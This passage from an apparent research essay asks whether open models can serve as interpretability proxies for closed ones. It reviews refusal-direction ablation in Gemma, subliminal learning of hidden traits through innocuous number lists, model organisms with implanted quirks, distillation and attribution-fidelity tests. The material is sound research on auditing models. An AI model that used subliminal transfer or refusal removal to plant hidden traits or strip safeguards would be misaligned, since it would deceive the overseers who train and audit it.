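Galichin and colleagues then examined refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. They picked the 64 dictionary features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat model, and the 64 that did so in the base model. Only five features were in both sets. They used each set to approximate the refusal direction and tested both approximations in the chat model. Removing the one built from chat features cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from base features cut it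 only to about 70%. Adding the chat-feature approximation made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, compared with less than 5% for the base-feature one.

A researcher who used the base model as a proxy would thus have had the right dictionary but chosen the wrong entries from it. Part of the mismatch may come from the prompts, because the base model has no chat template and received the requests in a different format. Galichin and colleagues did not compare two chat models that different teams had trained from the same base, which would be closer to the case of gpt-oss and GPT-4.1. Their result is still a reason to ask when a behaviour arose, because common ancestry is better evidence for mechanisms that the models had before they separated than for anything either learned later.

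### Subliminal learning

Shared weights can have effects that are hard to predict from the models' outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out any mention of the animal and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. The copy came to prefer owls too. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different base models.

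A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how a student can pick up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. Let the model's number output be a + b and its liking for owls be a. The teacher is a copy in which a is higher by 1, so its number output is also higher by 1. The student starts as another copy of the original model and is trained to match the teacher's number output. Gradient descent raises both weights by 0.5, because they affect that output equally. The student's liking for owls therefore rises by 0.5, even though its training data never mentioned owls. If the student were a different model, with a liking for owls of a − b, the same training would leave that liking unchanged.

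Cloud and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. Let δ be the change in weights that turned the shared model into the teacher, and J the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by s = η JᵀJδ, so

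s · δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The step can't point away from the teacher, whatever text the student trains on. This guarantee doesn't apply to a student with different weights, because its J is different.

Later experiments have shown that subliminal learning does not strictly require shared weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common, mostly using 160-million-parameter Pythia models. They counted how many students named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student, and measured how much the probability had risen in those successful runs.

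| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia 160M and OLMo 1B | 14% | 2.5 |

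Only the first row is a case of common ancestry. Sharing random starting weights helps much less, and among OLMo models it didn't help. In those tests, 37% of runs succeeded when teacher and student had the same starting weights but different training text, and 48% succeeded when they had the same text but different starting weights.

Larger models also show a wide gap between students that share the teacher's base model and students that don't. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that had been told to love cats wrote a million lists of numbers. After training on these lists, a student with the same Qwen weights named cats in 57–80% of its answers about favourite animals, and a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher that was better at counting letters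 answered 11,000 general requests. Training on those answers improved letter counting in a student with the same base model by 16.8 percentage points in one set-up and 32.5 in another. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a direction in the activations, much like the one Dadfar extracted from Llama. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activations along this direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires almost the same shift. Undoing the student's shift along this one direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

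Another experiment tested whether a direction for the same trait has the same side effects in two models. Each model had its own direction for a trait added to it, to see whether this helped it predict what another model had written under the influence of that trait. OLMo 3 got worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, but the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3, which belong to the same family, got better at predicting each other's. This is encouraging for someone using a sibling model as a proxy, because it suggests that a direction found in one would have similar effects in the other, even on text unrelated to the trait. The OLMo and Qwen result is more relevant to Llama and Claude, which have no known common ancestry.

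Subliminal learning is easily disrupted, however, so its absence is only weak evidence against common ancestry. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that the effect vanished with full fine-tuning and depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, and in 20% under one that called it ChatGPT. Tang and colleagues did get the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia, so the paper's title is too strong, but its finding about system prompts still holds.

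A positive result can be ambiguous too. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text. Students that shared the teacher's weights had no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer seems to come from students imitating the probabilities the teacher gives to animal names, which any student with a compatible vocabulary can do.

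### Later training that changes more

The leading closed models go through long reinforcement learning. The little direct evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts a model's existing mechanisms rather than rebuilding them. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares three versions of the same Qwen model: the base, one fine-tuned on written examples and one trained with reinforcement learning. It uses a single feature dictionary for all three and scores how strongly each feature belongs to each version. Fine-tuning on examples produced many features that belonged mainly to the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer, and mostly changed how strongly the model used features that all three versions shared.

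This was true of models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Developers of leading models may use far more reinforcement learning than these experiments did, and nobody outside those developers has measured its effect on their models. A change in how strongly a model uses its features can also matter a great deal, as refusal in Gemma showed.

A different problem arises when researchers change the proxy. If an open model lacks the behaviour they want to explain, they often fine-tune it on examples until the behaviour appears. The result is called a model organism. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 of these, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on unrelated web text, then subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's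 on the first five tokens. The average difference often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. When they added this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista with text about cakes.

An AI agent that could see these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and the specific details over 30 times better. Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted, learning a constant push towards one subject because all the training examples concerned it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the push. A target that picked up the same behaviour during broad training would probably never have had this push, so a correct explanation of the model organism might not apply to the target.

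In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how much the training method matters when the behaviour is the same. They trained 61 versions of two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to show one of three quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each until nearly all versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often, mostly to within six percentage points.

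The main interpretability tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator who didn't know the quirk had to identify it from the oracle's answers. The investigator succeeded 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% when Szablewski and colleagues had mixed the quirk into the model's normal training instead of adding it at the end. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap, though they checked this for only one quirk.

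Common ancestry and equal behaviour were not enough to make the quirk equally visible in all the OLMo versions, which descend from the same pretrained weights. This is indirect evidence about mechanisms, because the score measures how well a tool works. Two versions could produce a quirk in the same way while other changes made it harder to read in one of them. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a re-analysis of these models, partly supports this interpretation. One tool, which uses the last layer to translate activations into words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability (a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on exam questions). Some of the variation may therefore reflect how much the training disturbed the model as a whole.

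### Distillation

Some open models may instead be distilled from closed ones into separate weights. Haskins and Adams compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with DistilGPT2, a distilled version with six. The task was to continue a sequence of numbers hidden among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". In both models, they looked for components whose removal caused at least a 20% drop in the log-odds of the correct number against the last number shown.

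Both circuits were essential to predicting the right number. Removing the teacher's circuit reduced its log-odds in favour of that number from 6.12, or about 450 to 1, to −0.28. Removing the student's circuit reduced its log-odds from 3.75 to −0.31. The models differed internally. The teacher has a head in an early layer that attends to earlier occurrences of similar items, and Haskins and Adams found no head like it in the student. The student also combined several functions in single components and depended more heavily on each of them. Haskins and Adams saw similar differences between BERT and DistilBERT, and between Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B, a smaller model derived from it.

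A student model's heavier dependence on individual components is a concern for anyone using it as a proxy for its teacher. The two models may give the same answers on ordinary prompts, but an input that disrupts one component could impair the student more.

These students inherited weights from their teachers, though, so they aren't clean examples of distillation without ancestry. Nvidia made Minitron by removing layers from Llama and retraining the rest, and DistilBERT began with every other layer of BERT. Their circuits still changed, so the study is also evidence against relying on ancestry after a model has shrunk. Because the students are smaller than their teachers, the study can't separate the effect of distillation from that of having fewer layers.

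Szablewski and colleagues provide a cleaner case. They used their 61 models as teachers and always gave the student a different base model, to rule out subliminal learning. The students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the investigator identified only 16.3% of the students' quirks, compared with 41.1% for models trained on the quirk directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student doesn't pick up the unnatural style of the original training data, because it learns the quirk only from its teacher's ordinary replies. A tool that reveals a behaviour in the teacher may therefore well miss it in the student. The distilled classifiers of Nielsen and colleagues also lost concepts that their teachers had. Together, these results make distillation weak evidence for a shared mechanism, even when the student imitates its teacher very well.

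### Separately trained models

If Gemma and Gemini, or Llama and Claude, had no common ancestor, a researcher could still argue that capable models end up alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this. It proposes that models' representations converge as the models improve, because all of them are learning about the same world. To measure convergence, the researchers listed each input's nearest neighbours in two models' representations and counted how many neighbours the lists shared. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the scores reached only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper leaves open whether that is strong or weak.

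In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues fitted affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) between the activations of language models of different sizes. The maps could transfer a whole feature dictionary, which cut the compute needed to train one for the larger model by up to 50%. Probes and steering directions also worked well after the transfer. Separately trained models can thus have corresponding features with similar effects, but using the correspondence requires the map, which a user of Claude's API cannot fit.

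Several results count against a strong version of the hypothesis. The two image classifiers of Nielsen and colleagues had different internals despite nearly equal losses, and the models of Blank and colleagues differed on how a trait should affect a list of numbers. Similarity scores can also be too high. With 5,000 coordinates and only 5,000 inputs, a linear map can usually fit one model's vectors to another's perfectly even if the two models have nothing in common. Wider models will therefore seem to converge unless the map is tested on inputs not used to fit it.

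Models with similar representations can also compute differently, as the Clock and Pizza networks do. Sun and Toneva found that circuits differ between GPT-2 and Pythia but are similar across Pythia models of very different sizes. Those Pythia models cannot have a common ancestor, but they had the same developer, data and training recipe. For Gemma and Gemini, a shared recipe might be as good evidence of shared mechanisms as shared weights would be, though results from one task in one model family are weak support for this.

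### What each relation supports

The table applies this evidence to the three strongest of the six earlier claims. Each entry shows what the relation alone makes likely, before anyone compares the two models' outputs. "Light" training means ordinary fine-tuning, like that used to produce Vicuna.

| Relation between proxy and target | Similar representations | Same features with the same causal effect | Same circuit for a named behaviour |
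|---|---|---|---|
| Common ancestry, light later training; behaviour older than the split | likely | likely, in nearly the same coordinates | likely, possibly with added components |
| Common ancestry; behaviour learned after the split | likely | doubtful; the models may use different features from the same dictionary | not supported without further evidence |
| Common ancestry, then long reinforcement learning | likely in small models; unknown in leading ones | unknown | unknown |
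| Common ancestry, but the proxy was narrowly fine-tuned to show the behaviour | likely, with an added push towards the training topic | doubtful | doubtful |
| Distillation into separate weights | uncertain; the student may lose concepts | weak support | weak support |
| Separate training with the same data and recipe | likely, after a linear map | some support, after a linear map | some support, from one task in one family |
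| Separate training by different developers | partial | weak support | not supported; known counterexamples |

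## Testing whether both models rely on the same parts of the input

The relationship between two models can make some shared mechanisms more likely, but a researcher can also test for them by deleting part of the target's input. If the proxy takes its answer from one sentence of the prompt and the target works the same way, deleting that sentence should change both models' answers. Chlenski and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement, which is the most direct test of a shared mechanism that an API allows. It needs only the log-probabilities of two tokens and works for any pair of models, related or not.

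### The effect of deleting a sentence

Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels the constant C, so the log-odds of "yes" against "no", written ℓ here, are linear in the final hidden vector z:

ℓ = z · v, where v = u_yes − u_no

The vector v, the difference between the two tokens' last-layer vectors, is fixed for a given model. If deleting sentence i changes the final hidden vector from z to zᵢ, the log-odds change by

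Δℓᵢ = ℓ − ℓᵢ = (z − zᵢ) · v

This number is the sentence's attribution. It is positive if the sentence pushed the model towards "yes" and negative if it pushed towards "no".

The log-probability of "yes" alone would be a worse measure, because it hardly moves when a model is nearly certain. If a deletion lowers the probability of "yes" from 99.9% to 99%, the log-probability falls by 0.009, while the log-odds fall by 2.3.

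Suppose a passage has three sentences and the question is whether a bridge is free to cross. The proxy and the target both answer "yes" with log-odds of 4, or a probability of 98%.

| Sentence removed | Proxy's log-odds | Proxy's attribution | Target's log-odds | Target's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drivers pay no toll on the bridge." | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| "The city abolished its bridge fees in 1988." | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
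| "The bridge opened in 1932." | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The proxy relies mostly on the first sentence and the target on the second. Comparing only the most likely answers would not reveal this difference, because "yes" remains the most likely answer for both models after every deletion.

Chlenski and colleagues define two scores, both squared correlations (r²). Prediction fidelity is the r² between the two models' log-odds across all prompts, and attribution fidelity is the r² between their attributions across all the deleted pieces of all the prompts. For the three sentences above, the correlation between the attributions is −0.21, so r² is 0.04. Squaring hides the sign, so the plain correlation is worth reporting too.

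Neither score depends on the models' internal coordinates. The two toy models from earlier, whose hidden vectors differ by the matrix A, would score 1 on both because their outputs are equal for every prompt, including prompts with a sentence missing. Neither score depends on the scale of the log-odds either, which matters because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 on questions where Llama 3.1 8B's stay below 10.

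### Results for eleven models

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from four families. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on their own hardware. They used the other six through APIs: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. The Llama weights are public, so only the GPT and Gemini models among the six "closed" targets are actually closed.

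The table gives the median over all 55 pairs of models on four benchmarks. The numbers come from the paper's November 2026 revision.

| Benchmark | Task | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | true-or-false question about a passage | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, removing single words | the same | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| ANLI, three levels of difficulty | whether a claim follows from a text, contradicts it or neither | 0.443 to 0.531 | 0.265 to 0.308 |
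| WinoGrande | which of two options fills a blank | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| RACE | exam question with four options | 0.791 | 0.334 |

ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so their scores use a generalisation of r² and are not on the same scale as the others. For the 30 pairs that combine a locally run model with an API model, the BoolQ medians are somewhat lower, at 0.669 and 0.404.

A high score on one task does not guarantee a high score on another. Llama 3.1 8B had a median attribution fidelity to the three larger Llama models of 0.450 on BoolQ but 0.025 on WinoGrande.

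To interpret a score of 0.451, a researcher needs to know what two models would score without responding to the content of the sentences, and what a model would score against itself. On BoolQ, two models can score well without using the same evidence, because the deleted pieces include the instructions and the question as well as the passage. Deleting the question makes almost any model less likely to give its original answer. Chlenski and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling one model's attributions among pieces with the same role and position, using prompts that matched in the correct answer and in each model's answer. The shuffled data still gave a median r² of 0.175. When they counted only sentences from the passage, the shuffled value fell to 0.017, while the real value fell only to 0.404. The passage-only score is therefore the better measure of whether two models use the same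 evidence.

To find the upper limit, they ran every model five more times. The local models gave identical results, but two runs of GPT-4o correlated at 0.953 and two runs of GPT-4.1 at 0.958. Random noise therefore limits the r² between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to the product of these correlations, 0.913, and no other pair had a lower limit. Noise explains little of the gap between 0.451 and 1.

The repeat runs also showed that the targets had changed. Gemini gave the same output in all five runs, but these outputs correlated at only 0.925 with those from a run about two months earlier. The effect on the medians was small, but someone who ran each model only once would miss it.

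The drop to 0.168 for single words is not due to noise either, since the score is just as low between local models. Removing one word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence whose meaning has hardly changed, and two models may respond to that differently. A good score for sentences therefore does not support an explanation at the level of words, which needs its own test.

### Why similar attention is weak evidence

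One model's attention may be a poor guide to which parts of the input another model relies on, although researchers often treat similar attention patterns as a sign that two models work alike. Among the five local models, attention from the final position to each piece of the prompt, averaged over all heads and layers, had a median r² of 0.904 between models. But one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

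Part of the reason is that attention is never negative, so a sentence that supports "yes" and one that supports "no" may receive equal attention but have opposite effects. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the direction of the effects, mean attention explained 20% of the variation in their size, or 14% for passage sentences alone.

Attention also shows only where a head reads from, and not what it adds to the hidden vector. In the toy model, v is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), so only the first coordinate of z affects the choice between "yes" and "no". A deletion that changes z by (0, 3) leaves the log-odds alone, and one that changes it by (0.5, 0) moves them by 0.5. The general rule is

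Δℓ = |Δz| · |v| · cos θ

where Δz is the change in the hidden vector and θ is its angle to v. Two models can read the same sentence equally closely and write the result in directions with different consequences for the answer.

Averaging over heads also discards information. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learns a separate weight for each head from the measured effects of random deletions in the same model. The weighted attention predicted the effects of new deletions about as well as running those deletions did, even where plain averages were quite inaccurate.

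The length of Δz is a more useful internal signal. On passage sentences alone, its length in one model explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. An open proxy's internals can therefore help predict how much a sentence matters to the target, though not which answer the sentence favours. Chlenski and colleagues' abstract describes both the length of Δz and attention as stable across models but weakly predictive. For the length of Δz, this is correct over all pieces of the prompt, because deleting part of the instructions moves every model's hidden vector a long way but barely affects its answer.

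### When prediction fidelity overstates and when it understates

The scores of 0.718 and 0.451 suggest that models' answers match more closely than the parts of the input they rely on. Chlenski and colleagues stated this conclusion firmly in the abstract on the conference's website, writing that models that give the same answer "often disagree on why" and that agreement on predictions is "necessary but insufficient" for applying a mechanistic finding to another model. Their revised analysis complicates both claims.

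Prediction fidelity can be high mostly because both models can do the task, since it pools questions whose correct answer is "true" with questions whose correct answer is "false". Suppose both models have log-odds of around 10 on the first group and around −10 on the second, with a standard deviation of 3 within each group and no relation between the models' deviations. With equally large groups, r² would be 0.84, even though one model's log-odds would not help predict the other's within either group. Attributions are less affected because each is a difference between two log-odds for the same question.

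| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs in which prediction is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

The gap narrows or disappears within one correct answer. It reverses among questions that both models get right, where the models agree more about which sentences matter than about how confident to be.

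If agreement on predictions means similar confidence, the last two rows are evidence against the claim that it is "necessary". The claim holds up better if agreement means giving the same answer, as the case of Qwen and GPT-4o will show. The revised abstract calls prediction-level agreement only "insufficient", which is easier to defend. It is still reasonable to say that models often disagree on why, because an attribution fidelity of about 0.5 leaves half of the variation unexplained. But the data no longer support a general rule that models agree less on reasons than on answers.

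Prediction fidelity is still an easy way to choose between proxies. Its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94 across the 55 pairs, so the model that best predicts the target's answers is usually also the best guide to which parts of the input the target relies on. Some of that correlation may come from the smallest Qwen model, which is in ten of the pairs and scored poorly on both measures.

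### Qwen 2.5 14B as a proxy for GPT-4o

A researcher can't tell from an average over thousands of prompts whether to trust the proxy on a particular prompt. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to judge this from the proxy alone. They calculated how far each sentence in the passage pushed the proxy towards the answer it gave, and called the largest value the proxy's support on that prompt. In the bridge example, the proxy's support is 3. A model that answers "true" with great confidence can have low support, for instance if it can answer from the question alone.

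They then ranked the BoolQ prompts by Qwen 2.5 14B's support and compared its most influential passage sentence with GPT-4o's.

| | Top third by Qwen's support | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and GPT-4o have the same top sentence | 82% | 47% |
| r² between their passage attributions | 0.57 | 0.14 |

On the top third, picking a sentence at random would match GPT-4o's 29% of the time. Picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time, without using a model. The fair measure of Qwen's contribution is therefore the increase from 63% to 82%, not from 29%. Qwen also provides the size and direction of each effect, which a count of shared words cannot.

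The pattern held for all six API models. Qwen's top sentence matched theirs 76–86% of the time on the top third of prompts and 43–53% on the rest. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker proxy, reached 70–84% and 42–48%. Pairs of API models agreed with each other on 78% of the prompts in Qwen's top third, so on those prompts Qwen predicted a closed model's top sentence about as well as another closed model would have.

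Qwen's confidence did not work as a substitute for support. Its top sentence matched the targets' 57% of the time on the third of prompts where it was most confident, and 61% of the time on the rest.

The 82% match applies mainly to "true" answers, which Qwen gave on more than four-fifths of the prompts in its top third. Among its "false" answers, the match on high-support prompts was only 53–68%. A passage usually states in one sentence that something is true, but a "false" answer often depends on information the passage leaves out, and deleting sentences cannot test the effect of missing information.

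The limit on errors matters more for safety work because evaluators often want to explain why a target went wrong. When a target gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the same one, their top sentences matched on 66–80% of high-support prompts. When Qwen answered correctly, the match rate was 40–49%, no better than on low-support prompts, so a proxy that does not make the target's mistake is a poor guide to its cause.

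### What deletion cannot show

All four benchmarks are classification tasks, in which a few log-odds summarise the answer. No such summary exists for an essay or a plan. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that each generated token is an output that then becomes part of the input for later tokens. The same attribution method therefore produces different maps for a word in the same reply, depending on whether the earlier words of that reply are treated as output to explain or as given context. A comparison between a proxy and a target has to fix this choice in advance and apply it to both.

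Deletion also creates unusual prompts. A passage may still refer to "this law" after the sentence introducing the law has been deleted, and the models may react to the broken reference as much as to the lost evidence. *ICE* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of language models, found in six languages that how faithful an explanation is judged to be depends on how the tester alters the input. A researcher can repeat part of the test by replacing sentences with neutral ones instead of deleting them, and check whether the ranking of proxies stays the same.

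Deleting one sentence at a time misses duplicated evidence. If two sentences in a passage both state that the bridge is free and the model needs only one of them, deleting either won't change its answer, so both appear irrelevant. Deleting pairs would catch this, but an eight-sentence passage has 28 pairs to test.

Most importantly, attributions do not reveal the circuit. The Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms to add two numbers, but both networks need both numbers, so removing either number would ruin the answer in each. Low attribution fidelity is therefore more informative about circuits than high fidelity.

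### Other interventions through an API

Chlenski and colleagues also changed the instructions instead of the passage. They gave all eleven models ten alternative system prompts on 400 of the hardest ANLI questions, and measured how each prompt shifted the models' log-odds from their values under the original prompt. Across pairs of models, the mean r² was 0.480 for the log-odds but 0.092 for the shifts. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.840 and 0.095. Although these two models came from the same developer and answered very similarly, the effect of a new prompt on one hardly helped to predict its effect on the other. Run-to-run noise may explain some of the low correlation between shifts, since noise affects r² more when the shifts are small.

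*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more optimistic result. It uses LIME and Kernel SHAP, two standard methods that query a model with many altered copies of an input (1,000 in this case) and fit a simple formula that predicts the model's answer from the parts that remain. Doing this with GPT-4o costs over $100 for 50 inputs, so the paper fits the formula to a small open model's replies and uses it to explain GPT-4o. These explanations achieved over 90% of the fidelity of those built from GPT-4o's own replies. On exam questions, for example, a formula fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B's replies predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered inputs with 80.8% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for one fitted to GPT-4o's replies.

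The two papers measure different things. Liu and colleagues count how often the formula predicts the right answer, and many alterations don't change the answer. If 75% of the altered copies kept the original answer, a formula that always predicted that answer would score 75% without identifying any important part of the input. Their method also uses a proxy's explanation only for inputs on which both models give the same answer, and only for tasks where the proxy has passed a check on up to 50 inputs. Chlenski and colleagues' main scores include every prompt and depend on the size of each effect.

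A practical test by Liu and colleagues better shows how useful a proxy model's explanations are for GPT-4o. They removed as many worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts as they could while keeping at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 46% of the examples when choosing at random, 55% when using the proxy's explanations and 60% when using GPT-4o's own. Liu and colleagues report that the proxy reached 91% of the result with GPT-4o's explanations. The proxy provided about two-thirds of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's own explanations did.

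Similar shortcuts work within a model family. *AttriBoT* (2024) found that deleting parts of the input had highly correlated effects in a small model and a larger one of the same family, when both scored a reply that the larger model had written. In Chlenski and colleagues' data, median attribution fidelity on BoolQ was only slightly higher within families (0.489) than across them (0.439).

When a model reasons before answering, an evaluator can also intervene on its reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint at the start of a model's reasoning, keeps the user's question fixed and checks whether the final answer follows the hint. Comparing this effect in a proxy and a target would test whether both depend on their written reasoning in the same way. The test requires an API that lets the user write the beginning of the reasoning, and providers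 that hide the reasoning have little reason to offer one.

### Running the test on sampled text

For targets that return no log-probabilities, such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra, the researcher has to estimate the log-odds by sending each version of the prompt many times and counting the answers. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) estimates next-token probabilities for Claude and Gemini the same way.

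The standard error of log-odds estimated from n replies is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". An attribution is the difference between two such estimates, so if p is similar in both versions of the prompt, its standard error is larger by a factor of √2. This gives the number of replies needed for each version:

| True probability of "yes" | Replies for a standard error of 0.5 | Replies for a standard error of 0.2 |
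|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 200 |
| 90% | 89 | 556 |
| 99% | 808 | 5,051 |
| 99.9% | 8,008 | 50,050 |

On average, BoolQ prompts have 8.4 pieces and so need 9.4 versions, including the full prompt. A study of 100 prompts on which the target outputs "yes" 90% of the time would take about 84,000 requests at the lower precision, compared with 940 if the API returned log-probabilities.

The lower precision may be good enough. If the true attributions have a standard deviation of 1, two runs with a standard error of 0.5 correlate at 0.8, and an attribution fidelity of 0.45 would be measured as 0.36. The researcher can repeat the measurement to estimate the correlation between runs, then divide the measured score by it to correct the score. Extra replies are most useful for the full prompt, because an error there affects every attribution calculated from it.

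When the target almost always gives the same answer, no affordable number of replies is enough to estimate how often it would give the other one. A rate below 1/n will probably look like zero in n samples, according to *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), which used at least 16,384 samples per problem for this reason. GPT-4.1's log-odds exceed 30 on some BoolQ questions, and at 30 only one reply in ten trillion would give the other answer. Log-probabilities have a milder form of the same problem. The 19 tokens listed by GPT-4.1's API sometimes included no spelling of one of the answers, so Chlenski and colleagues had to drop about a quarter of the pieces in comparisons that involved GPT-4.1.

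Counting therefore limits the test to questions on which the target is unsure, and these are not typical. Among the Qwen models, the mean r² between attributions within a prompt was 0.27 for the fifth of prompts with the lowest confidence and 0.61 for the fifth with the highest. A score from sampled replies may understate how well the proxy would do on the questions the researcher had to leave out.

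If the target reasons before it answers, counting replies has the advantage of averaging over the lines of reasoning the model might sample. The resulting log-odds no longer correspond to a single hidden vector, so the linear formula does not apply, but the comparison between models still makes sense. The proxy should also reason before it answers, and the researcher should count its replies in the same way.

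*Forking Fast* (2026) makes a related kind of sampling 4 to 15 times more efficient. It estimates how the likely outcome changes from token to token as a model writes, and pools replies from neighbouring positions, where the outcome is usually almost the same. The saving probably does not carry over to deleting sentences from the input, because one sentence may be decisive and the next irrelevant.

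A cheaper option is to test only the proxy's prediction. The researcher deletes the proxy's top sentence from one copy of the prompt and a control sentence from another, then compares how often the target answers "yes". If the rates are 70% and 90%, about 60 replies to each copy give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Word overlap alone found GPT-4o's top sentence on 63% of high-support prompts, so the control should be the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The researcher should use only prompts where the proxy picked a different sentence.

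## Measuring how much each observation is worth

Suppose the target passes the cheap test of the proxy's prediction. Deleting the proxy's top sentence lowers the share of "yes" answers from 90% to 70%, and deleting the control sentence changes nothing. How strongly this supports a shared mechanism depends on how often models with a different mechanism would pass too. Forensic scientists face the same problem when two fingerprints match, and they express the value of the match as a likelihood ratio:

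LR = P(observation, if the claim is true) / P(observation, if the alternative is true)

If 80% of models that share the proxy's mechanism would pass the test, and 40% of models that don't share it would also pass, the ratio of these rates is 2. If only 4% of the others would pass, it is 20. The target's replies look the same in both cases. In the Pony Alpha comparison, all four tokenizers gave the right count for "Hello, world!", so that match had a ratio of 1 and gave no evidence for one tokenizer over the others.

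PCAST, a council of scientists that advised the US president, argued in a 2016 report that a match has no value as evidence until someone has measured how often the method produces false matches. The council cited a judge in an early DNA case, who wrote that without such a number a jury cannot tell whether a match is as ordinary as a portrait with two eyes or as rare as the Mona Lisa.

A ratio of 20 does not by itself make the claim 95% likely, because the claim's probability also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. A test with a 4% false-match rate should produce about four matches when run on 100 unrelated open models.

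### Rules from forensic reporting

The *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (ENFSI, 2015), published by a network of European forensic laboratories, sets out how examiners should assign these ratios. An examiner has to name the alternative, and must not choose one just because it makes the ratio large. If the alternative were that the target has nothing in common with the proxy, almost any similarity would seem like strong evidence. A fairer alternative is that another developer trained the target separately, to a similar level of ability and on similar web text. The ratio compares only the two stated claims, and both may be false.

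Before the examination, the examiner lists the possible findings and estimates the probability of each under both claims, at least to the nearest order of magnitude. A researcher who does this may discover that a planned test can't distinguish between the claims and isn't worth running. Setting the probabilities in advance also makes it harder to count every result as support, as happened with Pony Alpha's emoji. If the results are already known, ENFSI suggests that a colleague who hasn't seen them assign the probabilities.

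ENFSI also warns against answering an easier question than the one in dispute. Suppose an assault suspect has the victim's DNA on his hands and says it came from ordinary social contact. The ratio may be enormous for the claim that the DNA is the victim's, which nobody disputes, and a court could mistake it for proof of the assault. Evidence of common ancestry is just as easy to mistake for evidence of shared mechanisms. A match on the elliptical signature might have a ratio in the millions for the claim that two models have the same last layer, but near 1 for the claim that they refuse requests in the same way.

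### Confident examiners

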